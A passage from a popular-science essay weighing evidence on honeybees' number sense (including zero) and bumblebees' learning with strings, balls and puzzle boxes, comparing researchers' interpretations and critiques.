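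In one test, bees chose between a card with five shapes, more than they had seen in training, and a card with two or three. Hess reports in *Bees Understand the Abstract Math Concept of Zero, New Study Shows* that bees trained to pick "more" were right about 75% of the time and those trained to pick "fewer" about 68%. The "fewer" group did almost as well when one of the cards was blank. Science News' *Bees join an exclusive crew of animals* reports that this group chose a blank card over a single shape 63% of the time. They did much better when the choice was between a blank card and six shapes. Howard took this as a sign that the bees treated zero as a quantity, because people and other animals also find it easier to distinguish two numbers when the difference between them is larger.

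The training rewards alone don't explain a preference for the blank. Nature News' *Honeybees can count to zero* (2018) describes a version in which the training cards had two to five shapes, and cards with one shape or none appeared only in the tests. If every pair of numbers came up equally often in training, then for a bee in the "fewer" group, two was the right answer every time it appeared, three was right two-thirds of the time, four a third of the time and five never. A bee that had learned only how often each number was rewarded would have no basis for choosing between one shape and a blank. If she preferred the blank, she was probably extending the trend to numbers she hadn't seen in training.

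Hess writes that bees in the "fewer" group sometimes chose two shapes over the blank. The researchers attributed this to the many times the bees had been rewarded for choosing two.

### "This one surprised even me"

Avarguès-Weber had expected the bees to see a blank sheet as irrelevant and quite unlike the cards they had trained on. She said in WHYY's *Math bee*, an NPR story, that the team was "very surprised and happy" with the result. Chittka, who studies bee intelligence at Queen Mary University of London and was not involved in the experiment, told Nature News that he had often said no clever behaviour in bees surprised him, "but this one surprised even me".

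Andreas Nieder, a neuroscientist at the University of Tübingen who studies how animals' brains represent number, called the result "quite amazing". He had earlier divided the understanding of zero into four levels, and Howard, Dyer and Avarguès-Weber used a similar scale in *The honey bee understands the concept of zero*. At the lowest level, an animal only registers that a stimulus is absent. At the second, it treats "nothing" as a category it can act on, for example by responding differently to a lit room and a dark one. At the third, it ranks nothing below one, two and three. The fourth level, which only humans have shown, is using a symbol for zero in calculations. Howard and her co-authors put bees on the third level, along with some monkeys, a chimpanzee and an African grey parrot called Alex.

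Many accounts of the study moved quickly from the third level to the fourth. CNRS's *Bees and the thought of naught* (2018) said the work had proved insects capable of "mathematical abstraction", and noted that zero came late to human mathematics. But that history is mostly about zero as a written number with rules for calculating, which the Indian mathematician Brahmagupta set down in 628. A Roman shopkeeper had no numeral for zero but could still see that an empty basket held fewer apples than a basket with one. The comparison with young children is fairer, since they have trouble ranking nothing below one, as Howard and Avarguès-Weber both point out. However, children usually have to show this understanding by using number words or answering a question, while the bees only had to land on their choice.

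### Sums and symbols

The same team published two further experiments in 2019. In one, a bee in a Y-shaped maze first saw a group of shapes that were all blue or all yellow. If the shapes were blue, the sugar was at the display with one more shape, and if they were yellow, it was at the display with one fewer. After two blue shapes, for example, she had to choose three. The researchers saved first groups of three shapes for the tests, where the bees chose correctly about two-thirds of the time.

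A bee could do well on this task without adding or subtracting exactly one, though news reports called it addition and subtraction. All the displays had between one and five shapes. If every possible wrong answer came up equally often, a bee that chose "more than the sample" after blue and "fewer" after yellow, and guessed when both options fitted, would be right about 79% of the time. Only trials where both options fit this rule, such as a choice between three and four after two blue shapes, can distinguish it from arithmetic.

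In the other experiment, ten bees learned to match a symbol to two or three shapes, and a second group learned to match two or three shapes to a symbol, according to IFLScience. The bees reached 75–80% accuracy in training and 60–65% in tests with new shapes, ScienceAlert reports. Neither group could then do the task in reverse. A bee that had learned to go from the symbol to two shapes did not go from two shapes to the symbol, whereas a child who knows what "2" means can do both. On that evidence, the bees had learned to link symbol and number in only one direction, which falls well short of using a symbol to represent a number.

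The psychologists Samuel Shaki and Martin Fischer made a broader complaint in a 2020 comment titled "Nothing to dance about". According to the review *Quantitative abilities of invertebrates*, they thought that the mix of rewards and punishments might have biased the bees' choices, and that the transfer tests were too easy. They also wanted tests using sums with the same answer, such as 4 − 1 and 2 + 1, to compare adding and subtracting fairly. They concluded that the experiments had not yet shown symbols, arithmetic or abstract concepts in bees.

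Avarguès-Weber, Howard and colleagues (2020) defended the work in *Reply to comment on Howard et al. (2019)*. According to the review, they answered that they had used thousands of different patterns and had controlled for total area, density, spatial arrangement and how widely the shapes spread across the card. This list of controls is unusually long, but it omits the length of the shapes' outlines.

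### When outline stands in for number

Numerosity is the number of items in a set, as distinct from their size, area or outline. It is very hard to change numerosity and leave everything else alone. Howard's team kept the total black area the same on every card with shapes, so that a bee couldn't simply look for less black. To do that, they had to make the shapes smaller when there were more of them, and several small shapes have more edge than one big shape of the same total area. With squares that cover 4 units of area in all, the figures are:

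| Squares on the card | Side of each | Total area | Total outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 4 | 11.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 4 | 19.6 |

A bee that had learned to go to the card with less edge would therefore choose the smaller number every time. She would also choose the blank card, which has no edge, and might well find it easier to tell a blank from six squares (a difference of 19.6) than from one (a difference of 8). These are the two findings that looked most like an understanding of zero, and the bee would produce both without using number.

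MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues (2021), in *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks*, measured Howard's cards and found that two visual cues were in fact strongly correlated with the number of shapes. The correlation was 0.93 for the length of the shapes' outlines, where 1 would mean that the two always rose together, and 0.92 for spatial frequency, which is roughly how often light and dark alternate across the picture. It was only 0.44 for the convex hull, the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the shapes.

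They then trained 20 honeybees in Finland and China on the same kind of cards, with one to four shapes. Half the bees were trained to choose "more" and half "fewer". They needed about 41 choices to reach 80%. With a new shape they still followed the rule 71% of the time, much as Howard's bees had. The researchers next offered them cards on which the other cues no longer increased with the number of shapes. Long, thin shapes make this possible. Two rectangles measuring 4 by 0.5 have the same total area as the squares in the table, but their total outline is 18, more than that of four squares.

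| Test | Choices that fitted the trained rule by number | Choices that fitted it by outline and the other cues |
|---|---|---|
| New shape, with number and cues in agreement | 71% | 71% |
| Two shapes against two, with different cues | No right answer | 67% |
| Three shapes against two, with cues the opposite way | 37% | 63% |

Bees that used only number would have had no preference in the second test and would have picked the correct number in the third. In the third test, bees trained on "more" mostly chose the card with two shapes. The experiment shows which kind of information the bees relied on more when the two conflicted, but they may also have learned something about number. It also can't separate the effects of outline, spatial frequency and convex hull, because all three changed together.

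MaBouDi and his colleagues built a nine-neuron model to go with the experiment. Seven neurons respond to different spatial frequencies, one makes the decision and one delivers the reward signal. The model learned "more" or "fewer" from Howard's cards, applied the rule to new shapes and larger sets, and ranked a blank card lowest, although no part of it registered the number of shapes.

An early draft of the paper was titled *Honeybees "cheat" on math tests*, but the published version is more cautious and states that it doesn't show all studies of animal number to be wrong. Irrelevant visual features also influence people when they judge number. MaBouDi and his colleagues cite an experiment in which adults compared sets of dots. The dots' size and spread had little or no connection with their number, but still accounted for half of the variation in the adults' performance.

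Howard's figures also fit the outline explanation less well than the table suggests. If only the difference in outline made a choice easier, one shape against a blank (a difference of 8) should be easier than five shapes against two or three (6.6 and 4 for squares of the same total area). But the bees in the "fewer" group did slightly worse with the blank, at 63% against 68%. The gap is small, and a blank card may have put some bees off for other reasons, so this is only weak evidence that they used number.

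### Looking at the cards as a bee does

In April 2026, all five researchers from the zero paper returned to the dispute with three others. In *Stimuli that fit*, Zanon, Vallortigara and colleagues (2026) argued that earlier analyses of the cards had left out low spatial frequencies, the coarse patterns that honeybees depend on because their compound eyes miss fine detail. When the team reanalysed the images over the range of frequencies that bees can see, cards with more shapes no longer had consistently higher spatial frequency. They concluded that the bees had responded to "true numerosity".

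Newspapers and universities mostly treated the question as settled. Monash University's *Bees pass the maths test* announced that "the verdict is in". The new analysis seriously weakens the claim that spatial frequency explains the results, and with it the nine-neuron model, which relied on that cue. But it analysed pictures, while the 2021 evidence that challenged the counting explanation came from the bees' behaviour. MaBouDi's bees clearly preferred one of two cards that each showed two shapes. A sense of number can't produce that preference, so if spatial frequency didn't produce it either, something else about the cards must have.

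The reanalysis is also weaker evidence of reasoning than some descriptions of it suggest. Popular Science's *Honeybees understand basic math* quotes the paper as saying that the finding "strongly suggests that bees were engaging in abstract numerical reasoning". Ruling out one simple cue makes number a more likely explanation, but an animal can respond to number without reasoning. Mirko Zanon, the first author, made a more modest claim in an interview with Giusti (2026), in *The Math Skills of Honey Bess*. He said that bees make a fast, direct estimate of how many items they see, which doesn't require counting. Howard used the phrase "number discrimination" and compared it to seeing which of two groups of apples is bigger, according to Straight Arrow News' *New study suggests bees can 'count,' but researchers aren't entirely sure why*.

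The best evidence that bees use number comes from new experiments in a 2026 preprint, *A numerical bias in honeybees*. Bees learned to tell two items from four while other cues changed along with the number. These cues were total area and outline for some bees and the convex hull for others. In later tests the bees relied mainly on number, which is nearly the opposite of what MaBouDi found. Differences between individual bees could partly reconcile the two results. Some bees used only number, while others switched between cues and followed the other cues when these conflicted with number, as most of MaBouDi's bees had.

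Two other experiments support a sense of quantity of some kind, though they fit poorly with the idea that bees always learn "more" or "fewer". In a 2019 study reported by Discover, bees were trained to find sugar at three dots, with two dots as the wrong answer for some bees and four for others. The researchers then offered each bee a choice between three dots and the number it had not yet seen. A bee that had learned "choose more" from three against two should have picked four, but most bees still chose three. Bees seem to learn a particular amount when the rewarded amount stays the same throughout training, and "more" or "fewer" when it keeps changing.

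In *An insect brain organizes numbers on a left-to-right mental number line* (2022), bees learned over 30 visits that a certain number of items meant sugar. They then saw two mirror-image cards, one on the left and one on the right, with the same number of the same shapes. They tended to go left when the number was smaller than the one they had learned and right when it was larger. Since both cards showed the same number, the bees must have been comparing what they saw with an amount they remembered.

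As of late 2026, it seems likely that honeybees can learn to respond to the number of items, at least when there are only a few, and that some use other cues if those are available. It seems less likely that they use number in daily life. In 2020 Howard's group gave bees with no training in number a choice between groups of artificial flowers that differed in number. The bees preferred three, four or twelve flowers to one, but they failed every comparison in which both groups had at least two.

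### A circuit with four neurons

Within six months, Chittka had offered a simple explanation for much of what had surprised him. Vasas and Chittka (2018), in *Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy Enables an Artificial Network of Four Neurons*, described a four-neuron circuit that estimates number and ranks a blank card below one shape. The circuit can be this small mainly because the bee inspects items one at a time as it flies.

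A person sees four dots on a card all at once, but a bee probably can't. She flies along the card at a distance of 1 or 2 cm, from which the model's 60-degree field of view covers a patch no more than about 2 cm across, and she passes over the items one at a time. Her brain therefore receives the card as a sequence of light and dark. MaBouDi, Galpayage Dona and colleagues (2020), in *Bumblebees Use Sequential Scanning of Countable Items in Visual Patterns*, found that bumblebees inspected items this way while solving number tasks. They also tested for outline, area and the other usual cues, which the bumblebees appeared not to use.

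The circuit turns the sequence into a score with four model neurons:

- A brightness neuron responds whenever the view becomes lighter or darker.
- A short-term memory neuron receives a strong signal from it and goes almost to its maximum at every change.
- A counting neuron receives a weak signal, so each change raises it only a little, and the small rises add up over the scan.
- An evaluation neuron subtracts the counting neuron's activity from the short-term memory neuron's.

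The more items the bee has passed, the lower the final score. Suppose, with invented numbers, the short-term memory stays at 1 during a scan and each item adds 0.1 to the counter. A blank card then scores 1, one shape scores 0.9, two score 0.8 and six score 0.4. In the simulation of Howard's task, the bee inspects cards in random order and lands with a probability proportional to the score. She would choose the blank over one shape 1 ÷ (1 + 0.9) = 53% of the time, and over six shapes 1 ÷ (1 + 0.4) = 71% of the time. Zero against six is therefore easier than zero against one, and this pattern was Howard's main evidence that zero had a place on the bees' number line. For the "more" task, the bee only has to reverse the rule and land when the score is low.

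The bee gives each card a score and then stays or leaves. She never compares two cards, just as the matching model for sameness never compared two colours.

The model chose the blank over two shapes, which Vasas and Chittka note that Howard's bees had failed to do. The popular account by Howard and colleagues omits this failure and says that the bees preferred the blank to any higher number. The failure is also hard to explain if bees place numbers on a line, because zero against two should then be easier than zero against one. The bees may have failed because they had found rewards at two shapes, as Howard's team suggested. Neither the simple circuit nor a pure concept of "fewer" includes the effect of those rewards.

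Vasas and Chittka had no film of Howard's bees, so they assumed an ideal flight path that crossed each item once. *Numerical Cognition Based on Precise Counting with a Single Spiking Neuron* (2020) points out that the connections in the four-neuron circuit were tuned by hand, which leaves open how a bee would learn them. Because real neurons are noisier than model ones, Vasas and Chittka expect that a bee would need tens of them instead of four, which is still a tiny part of its brain.

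Their model predicts that a bee will underestimate the number if it is delayed in the middle of a scan, because the counter fades within seconds. It also predicts that bees will do worse if they have to look from further away. The circuit should be unable to pick the middle of three numbers, since its rule is to land when the score is either above or below a certain value. The 2019 experiment with three dots comes close to testing this. Bees that had learned to choose three over two still chose three when the alternative was four, though under the circuit's rule they would have chosen four. The counter may still be right, because a bee could remember the score for three and look for something close to it, but the landing rule would have to change.

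### Whether this is counting

When people count chairs, they say number words in a fixed order, give each chair one word, and take the last word as the total. The four-neuron circuit does only the equivalent of the second step, taking each item once, and it can do that because the bee's flight path crosses each item once. Its activity rises as she goes along, but it has no separate states for "three" and "four". The circuit responds to changes between light and dark rather than to items themselves, so it might treat a large black ring as two dots, because a bee flying across the ring would cross two dark bands. An experimenter could test this with real bees. If they still treated the ring as one item, they would be using something more than this circuit.

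If bees can solve the card task with so little, it was easier than it looked. Most people who heard that bees understood zero imagined how they would do the task themselves, by counting the shapes, recalling that nothing is less than one, and choosing a card. Vasas and Chittka see little value in judging a task's difficulty by how hard it would be for someone who thinks in symbols. They say researchers should look at what the animal does with its body and how much computation that leaves for its brain. By that measure, learning to match colours may be harder for a bee than learning to prefer an empty card.

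Number sense may also be simpler than people thought, in humans as well as bees. Adults can tell at a glance that a crowd of 200 is larger than a crowd of 100, without counting, and Vasas and Chittka compare their circuit to this rough sense of amount. In *Counting insects*, a review written shortly before the zero experiment, Chittka and his co-authors ask whether number sense in small brains should surprise anyone and answer "Probably not". They cite an older model with 530 units that could estimate up to five items and, much like human infants, had trouble telling three from four. Nieder, who had called the bees amazing, has since moved towards a similar view. In *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* (2021), he and Khaled Nasr found that an artificial network trained only to recognise objects had developed units that respond to an empty set. They suggested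 that the bees' brains, too, might have represented empty sets before any training with them.

None of this shows that four neurons are enough for a person's understanding of zero. Someone who knows what zero is can say why 5 − 5 and 2 − 2 give the same answer, and can apply the idea to different things, such as money and goals. Bees have shown no such range, and their failure to reverse the symbol task suggests that what they learn stays close to the training. As with the matching model, bees may not use the circuit at all. When the zero result came out, one scientist told Eklavya, an Indian educational publisher, that nobody had any idea whether the concept of zero needs complex circuitry. The models have since shown that the test doesn't need it, but not whether the concept does.

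MaBouDi and his colleagues suggest changing which sense the bee uses as well as the picture she sees. Monkeys have matched a mixed series of shapes and tones to a display with the same number of squares. Tones have no outline or area, so the monkeys can't have relied on those features. Researchers could train a bee with two or three puffs of air and test her with two or three shapes. They would have to vary the length and spacing of the puffs, or she could learn how long the puffs lasted instead of how many there were.

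## Bumblebees that use strings, balls and puzzle boxes

The honeybees in the number experiments only had to land on the right card. Over the past decade, other researchers have given bumblebees tasks that require moving an object to get sugar water. Few flowers require anything like this, so a bee as rigid as the philosophers' *Sphex* wasp should fail.

### Pulling a string

Alem, Perry and colleagues (2016), in *Associative Mechanisms Allow for Social Learning and Cultural Transmission of String Pulling*, put blue artificial flowers under a low, transparent plastic table. Each flower had a string that stuck out past the table's edge. The bees already knew that blue flowers held sugar water. They could see the flowers through the table, but the gap under it was too low for them to crawl in.

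None of 291 untrained bees got the sugar in their first five minutes. They tried to reach it through the top of the table. Of the 110 given a second chance, two succeeded. They tried all sorts of methods and moved the string by accident while reaching for the flower. They took about four minutes, compared with 22 seconds for a practised bee.

Training worked better, but it was slow. The researchers started with a flower half covered by the table and moved it further under in stages. After about five hours, 23 of 40 bees could pull the string. Bees learned much faster by watching. Twenty-five untrained bees watched from a small cage while a trained bee pulled strings ten times, and 15 of them then got the sugar at the first attempt. In a test where the experimenters moved the flowers with thin nylon threads and no bee pulled, all 15 watching bees failed.

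The successful observers had probably learned where to go without learning how to pull the string. To test this, the team used a longer string and coiled most of it under the table, so the first tugs did not move the flower. An animal that understands the string leads to the flower should keep pulling, and some macaques and wolves have passed this test. All 27 bees that tried it after watching a demonstration failed. Alem and colleagues concluded that observers go to the place where they saw another bee feed, notice the string there, and learn to pull it by trial and error, because each tug brings the blue flower a little closer.

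Three of eight very experienced bees did pull the coiled string. They may have learned to link the string itself with sugar and so no longer needed to see the flower move.

Such simple learning was enough to spread the skill through a colony. The researchers put one trained bee in each of three colonies and let the foragers out in pairs. A typical learner first drank from flowers that the other bee had pulled out. She then followed that bee around, started touching the string, and pulled it alone after about five demonstrations. After 150 outings, roughly half the foragers in these colonies could pull strings, while none could in three colonies without a trained bee. One trained bee died after 58 outings, but her nestmates kept learning from one another.

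Wen, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Does bumblebee preference of continuous over interrupted strings ...*, tested for understanding in another way. They offered bees one flower with a string attached and another with a detached string. Bees with no experience of strings chose at random. Those that had learned to pull strings chose the attached string 76% of the time, as if they knew that a detached string was useless.

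But a flower on a string also looks like a lollipop, and the trained bees had seen that shape just before getting sugar. When the researchers covered the apparatus so that another group never saw the shape in training, those bees did not prefer the attached string. Bees trained in the ordinary way also chose at random when the attached string was coiled. The bees had probably matched what they saw with a remembered picture. Wen and colleagues note that New Caledonian crows also showed no clear preference for the attached string when they couldn't watch the food approach.

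Evolution could not have directly given bumblebees the skills to use strings, balls and puzzle boxes. These skills seem to have come from a general ability to repeat whatever brings sugar closer, with some help from watching other bees.

### Moving a ball to a goal

In the wild, bumblebees do things similar to pulling strings, so the behaviour could have been an extension of instinct, as The Christian Science Monitor's *How smart is a bumblebee?* (2017) explains. The London laboratory behind the string experiment therefore switched to balls. In *Bumblebees show cognitive flexibility by improving on an observed complex behavior*, Loukola, Perry and colleagues (2017) first taught bees where a small ball belonged. They then moved it away, and the bees had to bring it back to get sugar water.

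The demonstrators trained with three balls at different distances from the goal. The experimenters had glued down the two nearer ones, according to PBS's *Bees can use tools and train other bees to use them too* (2017), so these bees always fetched the furthest. Untrained bees watched this three times. When they were later alone with three unglued balls, most of the successful bees moved the nearest one, even when it was black and the ball they had seen moving was yellow.

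Bees learned more from watching a live bee or a model bee on a stick than from watching a ball pulled by a hidden magnet. The model pushed the ball forwards, but the bees that watched it preferred to walk backwards and pull, as the Los Angeles Times' *Even bumblebees can learn to use tools, scientists show* (2017) reports.

Loukola and his colleagues wrote that this showed "an unprecedented degree of behavioral flexibility in an insect". Lars Chittka, who supervised the project, said it put "the final nail in the coffin" of the idea that small brains limit insects to simple learning. Dave Goulson, a bumblebee expert at the University of Sussex who was not on the team, called the result fascinating in Science News' *Score! Bumblebees see how to sink ball in goal* (2017). He pointed out that bees walk backwards when they drag nesting material. The bees may therefore have put an old movement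 to a new use.

The experiment rules out blind copying, because a bee that only copied would have fetched the furthest ball. It is weaker evidence that the bees worked out a better route. A bee that has learned that a ball in the right place brings sugar may grab the first ball she meets, which is usually the nearest if she sets out from the goal. She would then save effort without comparing the distances.

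### A box that no bee opened alone

In *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning* (2023), by Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues, bees learned to open a box that could be opened in two ways. They used the method a trained bee in their colony had shown them, and kept using it even after discovering the other. Some bees in colonies without a trained bee also opened the box, so watching one helped but was not essential.

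Bridges, Royka and colleagues used a harder version of the box in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024). A bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, for no reward, and then push a red tab that turned the lid and uncovered the sugar. Two colonies had access to closed boxes for 36 hours over 12 days and a third for 72 hours over 24 days, all without a demonstrator. No bee opened a box, and the closest any came was pushing a blue tab fully aside, which happened only once.

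The researchers could train a demonstrator only by putting a temporary drop of sugar under the blue tab, which they had to withdraw gradually because bees lost interest if the first step went unrewarded too soon. Yet five of 15 untrained bees learned the whole sequence by foraging beside a trained bee for up to 13 hours, although they never got a reward for the blue tab.

Many researchers believe that only humans can learn from others what they could not have discovered alone. For example, nobody could work out how to split the atom without building on earlier generations' knowledge. Bridges and colleagues think their bees challenge that belief, though they acknowledge that one bee in a million might solve the puzzle box alone. Twenty-four days is a fair trial for bumblebees, which one study found forage for only about eight days on average.

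The way the bees learned looks less like human culture. Some demonstrators pushed the blue tab, walked or flew around, and came back to push the red one. Others squeezed between the two tabs and moved both in one continuous action. All five successful observers had watched squeezers. But so had ten of the 15 observers overall, so even if technique made no difference, all five successes would come from that group about one time in twelve.

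If the difference is real, a simple explanation is that squeezing almost merges the two steps, so the first comes just before the sugar. An observer that follows closely behind a squeezing bee makes much the same movements and then finds the sugar, without needing to know what the blue tab is for. Even the trained demonstrators often pushed the blocked red tab before trying the blue one, which suggests they had not understood how the lock worked.

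### A flower on the ceiling

Over a century ago, the German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler hung a banana out of a chimpanzee's reach and left some boxes nearby. The chimpanzee stacked the boxes and climbed up. Psychologists call this insight, meaning that an animal understands how to solve a problem without finding the answer by trial and error or copying it.

In June 2026 Loukola, by then working in Finland, published a bumblebee version in Science with Akshaye Bhambore and four other colleagues. Prisco's CNN article, *Bumblebees show advanced problem-solving skills in new experiment* (2026), describes the training. A bee entered a round chamber about 10 cm across and 3.2 cm high, where she could walk but not fly. The floor held a small foam ball and an artificial blue flower with sugar water. Once she was familiar with both, the researchers put the ball on top of the flower, so she had to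 push it off to drink.

For the test, the researchers moved the flower to the ceiling, just out of reach. The floor now had four pits shaped to hold the ball, one of them directly below the flower. The bee had to roll the ball into that pit and climb onto it. She had one test of at most 15 minutes, according to the notes with the team's data, *Data and code for: Spontaneous problem-solving in bumblebees* (2026).

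About 75% of the trained bees reached the flower. The researchers gave the same test to bees that had encountered only the flower and to bees that had encountered neither the flower nor the ball, but none of them solved it.

On its own, the 75% figure is not very strong evidence of insight. Upworthy's *Scientists tried to fool bumblebees into avoiding a flower* (2026) mentions a 2022 study from Animal Behaviour showing that bumblebees roll balls without a reward, perhaps as a form of play. A bee that rolls a ball around for 15 minutes among only four pits has a good chance of getting it into the right one.

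Bhambore told CNN that the bees had solved the task "without any trial and error". But in Michigan Public's *Bumblebees have tiny brains but they can solve problems like chimps* (2026), an NPR story, Loukola says some bees "needed more time and made more errors" before they succeeded. He also accepts that the first test, on its own, could reflect play and luck.

The team therefore made the test harder in two ways. In the first, a wall hid the flower from the ball's starting point, so the bees couldn't succeed just by steering the ball towards a flower they could see. Each bee had to find the flower, go back for the ball, roll it through a small opening and drop it into the pit. Of the 22 bees in the analysis, 16 succeeded, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Bumblebees Can Solve Problems on the Fly* (2026).

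The second experiment was a better test of whether the bees were rolling the ball at random. The ball started between two compartments that the bee could not see into, and the bee had earlier seen a flower in one of them. The trial ended as soon as the ball entered either compartment, so a bee that guessed had a 50% chance of being right. Refractor's *Bumblebees can solve problems like big-brained vertebrates* (2026) reports that 23 of 30 bees chose correctly, 16 of them by going straight there. If all the bees had been guessing, at least 23 would be right in only about one in 400 repeats of the experiment.

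That is good evidence that the bees remembered where the flower was and moved the ball accordingly. They may not have had to remember it for long, though. The flower was out of sight from the ball, but a bee could apparently go and look before she started. The data notes record how often each bee inspected the two compartments and whether she checked the flower's side last before moving the ball.

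### Insight or an extended association

Loukola told CNN the bees knew that if they couldn't reach the flower, they could move a ball "to make themselves bigger". The evolutionary biologist Nichola Raihani doubts this. In *Can bees stop doing stuff, please?* (2026), she points out that the only bees to succeed were those that had already got food by moving the ball. She thinks they relied on that learned association and could not have reasoned their way to the answer without it.

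Loukola explains the other groups' failure differently. He says a bee must first lose her fear of the ball, and must know that blue means sugar or she has no reason to try. The experiment doesn't show whether he or Raihani is right, because the unsuccessful bees had never encountered a ball at all, let alone pushed one to get sugar. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need to test bees that are used to the ball and have found that it moves, but have never got sugar by moving it. Success would count against Raihani's explanation, while ignoring the ball or rolling it about aimlessly would count against Loukola's.

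Some announcements made this harder to notice. In the University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science* (2026), Bhambore says that the bees "had never been trained to roll the ball". They hadn't been trained to roll it under a flower, but they had already got sugar by pushing it.

Raihani's explanation is also incomplete, because the association can explain why a bee bothers with the ball but not why she takes it to the flower. During training, the bees got sugar by pushing the ball away from the flower, but in the test they had to bring it to the flower. A bee that only repeated what had worked would therefore push it the wrong way.

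Two associations together might be enough to explain the behaviour, without the bee thinking of the ball as a step. She is drawn to the ball because moving it has been rewarded, and to the flower because it has held sugar. If she heads for the flower while still handling the ball, the ball goes with her. The pit then holds it in place, and she climbs it as she stretches towards the ceiling. Similarly, the honeybees' separate preferences for layout and difference could add up without forming a single thought.

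Pigeons have passed a similar test after learning the parts separately. In 1984 the psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleagues taught pigeons to push a box towards a green spot and, in other sessions, to climb on a box and peck a toy banana. When the banana was out of reach and the box was elsewhere, the birds pushed the box under the banana and climbed up. Pigeons that had learned to push the box but not to aim it at anything pushed it around without solving the problem. The bees had no training in aiming the ball at a target, so training is a weaker explanation for their success than for the pigeons'.

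The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Luck while playing | The ball enters either hidden compartment equally often | 23 of 30 bees chose the flower's side |
| Steering towards a visible flower | Bees fail when a wall hides the flower from the ball | 16 of 22 succeeded |
| Learned associations | Bees need to have got sugar by moving the ball, and will also move a ball too small to stand on | Bees without that training failed, but they had never met a ball; small balls untested |
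| Understanding the ball as a step | Bees that know only that the ball is harmless and movable can succeed, and bees choose objects that will lift them high enough | Untested |

The first two explanations now look unlikely, but it is still unclear which of the other two is right. In Scientific American's *Bumblebees use tools to solve complex problems* (2026), Bhambore says he hopes to test whether bees can tell a useful object from a useless one. A bee that ignored a small ball and fetched a large one on her first attempt would be much better evidence of understanding than a higher success rate on the current task.

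Bhambore also says that a very few bees cheated by hanging from the ceiling and trying to drink from the flower without using the ball. The researchers could not count this as success and left it out of the paper. A bee that was strongly attracted to the flower and kept trying different movements could find this solution, even though it may look like the cleverest of all. The two bees that first pulled a string without help had done much the same.

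### Small brains and a finished book

"Most people think insects are reflex-based machines," Loukola told the Guardian, as quoted in Smithsonian magazine. He hopes the results will change that view. He doesn't claim that bees think like humans, and according to CNN the study avoids the term "tool use", which animal researchers often argue over. He was less careful in the university's announcement, where he said that the animal must realise it can use an object as a tool.

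Whichever explanation is right, the experiment is evidence against the idea that bees act only on fixed reflexes. But so was the string experiment, which Alem and colleagues explained by association and trial and error. An animal can behave much more flexibly than fixed reflexes would allow and still not understand the problem it solves.

Chittka had worked with Loukola on the strings and the first ball experiment, but had no part in the 2026 study. He told the Guardian that bees show "how much intelligence you can squeeze into a small nervous system". He told CNN that the bee was like a person who sees that a lamp needs a new bulb, fetches a ladder from another room and carries it back to the right spot. He thought the bees were in one way more impressive than Köhler's chimpanzees, because some of the bees couldn't see their target when they set off.

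His comparison with the ladder relies on an assumption that Raihani disputes. People fetch a ladder rather than a football because they know the ladder will lift them. Nobody yet knows whether a bee would make that distinction. Chittka's point about small nervous systems is safer, because a very small brain produced the behaviour, however it did so.

Scientists outside the team were also impressed. James Nieh, a bee researcher in San Diego, told CNN that bees do not normally move objects to make platforms, and that these bees could move one in relation to a hidden goal they remembered. Cat Hobaiter, who studies primates at the University of St Andrews, told NPR that researchers had assumed bigger brains meant more powerful computation, and called the demonstration "really wonderful". In these comments, neither scientist discussed the missing comparison group. A biologist at Freethought Blogs,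 in *Respect the intelligence of all living things!* (2026), welcomed the study but added that it did not mean that bees' abilities were as broad as a chimpanzee's.

Raihani called the study "inconvenient". She had just finished *The Thinking Animal*, a book about where intelligence is found, and had felt able to set bees aside. She had taken intelligence to mean flexible behaviour, in which an animal gives up on what fails and finds something new, and had seen little good evidence of it in insects. At first she thought the bees might just have been playing with the ball until it happened to pass under the flower. The tests with barriers persuaded her otherwise, and she decided the book needed changes.

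She thinks the bees can be intelligent without reasoning or feeling anything like a person's sudden "aha", much as an electric car and a petrol car can both drive even though their engines are very different. She did not conclude that the bees had done either. The book is due out in 2027.

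## How the reactions compare

Raihani came away from the ball experiment with a higher opinion of bees. Chittka was amazed by the zero result, then helped to show that the task needed very little. Kacelnik accepted what slime moulds do but objected to the word "learning". Most reactions to the experiments are of one of these kinds, or a fourth:

- Some people raise their view of the organism, which can do more than they thought.
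- Some lower their view of the task. They accept that the organism did it but think it takes less than everyone assumed.
- Some deny that the test measured what the experimenters claimed, because the organism could have passed in another way.
- Some dispute the words. They accept the behaviour but wouldn't call it counting, learning or intelligence.

| Case | Raises view of organism | Lowers view of task | Denies the test measured it | Disputes the words |
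|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slime mould in a maze | Nakagaki's team | Solé and Pla-Mauri | Critics of the artificial maze | Kacelnik |
| Honeybees and relations | Giurfa | Cope and colleagues | Guiraud and colleagues | Cope and colleagues, in part |
| Honeybees and zero | Howard's team | Vasas and Chittka | MaBouDi and colleagues | Zanon, on "counting" |
| Bumblebees and the ball | Loukola, Chittka | Raihani, in part | Loukola himself, on the first test | The study avoids "tool use" |

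Arguing that a task is simpler than it seemed is easy to confuse with arguing that the test didn't measure the intended ability, since both make the result less impressive. Cope and colleagues accepted that bees pick the matching option and argued that a simple mechanism is enough to do this. MaBouDi and colleagues argued that their bees mostly weren't responding to number at all. A better-controlled experiment can answer MaBouDi's objection, but testing Cope's claim requires studying what the bee's neurons do. No experiment can settle a dispute about words, though researchers can ask which usage leads to better experiments.

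According to Origo, the critics in the table's first row complain that a regular maze is nothing like the places where the mould lives. This difference matters for claims about what the mould does in nature, but not for claims about what it can do.

Writers often fail to separate explaining the task physically from thinking less of the organism. Öz wrote that the mould's success could have less to do with intelligence than with efficiency, as if a physical explanation automatically made the mould less impressive. Levin and others accept the physical explanation but come to think more highly of the mould.

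### Surprise and evidence

The slime mould was described in 1895 as "a simple mass of protoplasm", according to Subramanian's Guardian report, quoted by Improbable Research. Nakagaki and his colleagues later won two Ig Nobel Prizes, which honour research that is both funny and thought-provoking. The maze study won the 2008 prize for cognitive science and the Tokyo map study won the 2010 prize for transportation planning, which is funny only to people who expect a slime mould to be bad at both.

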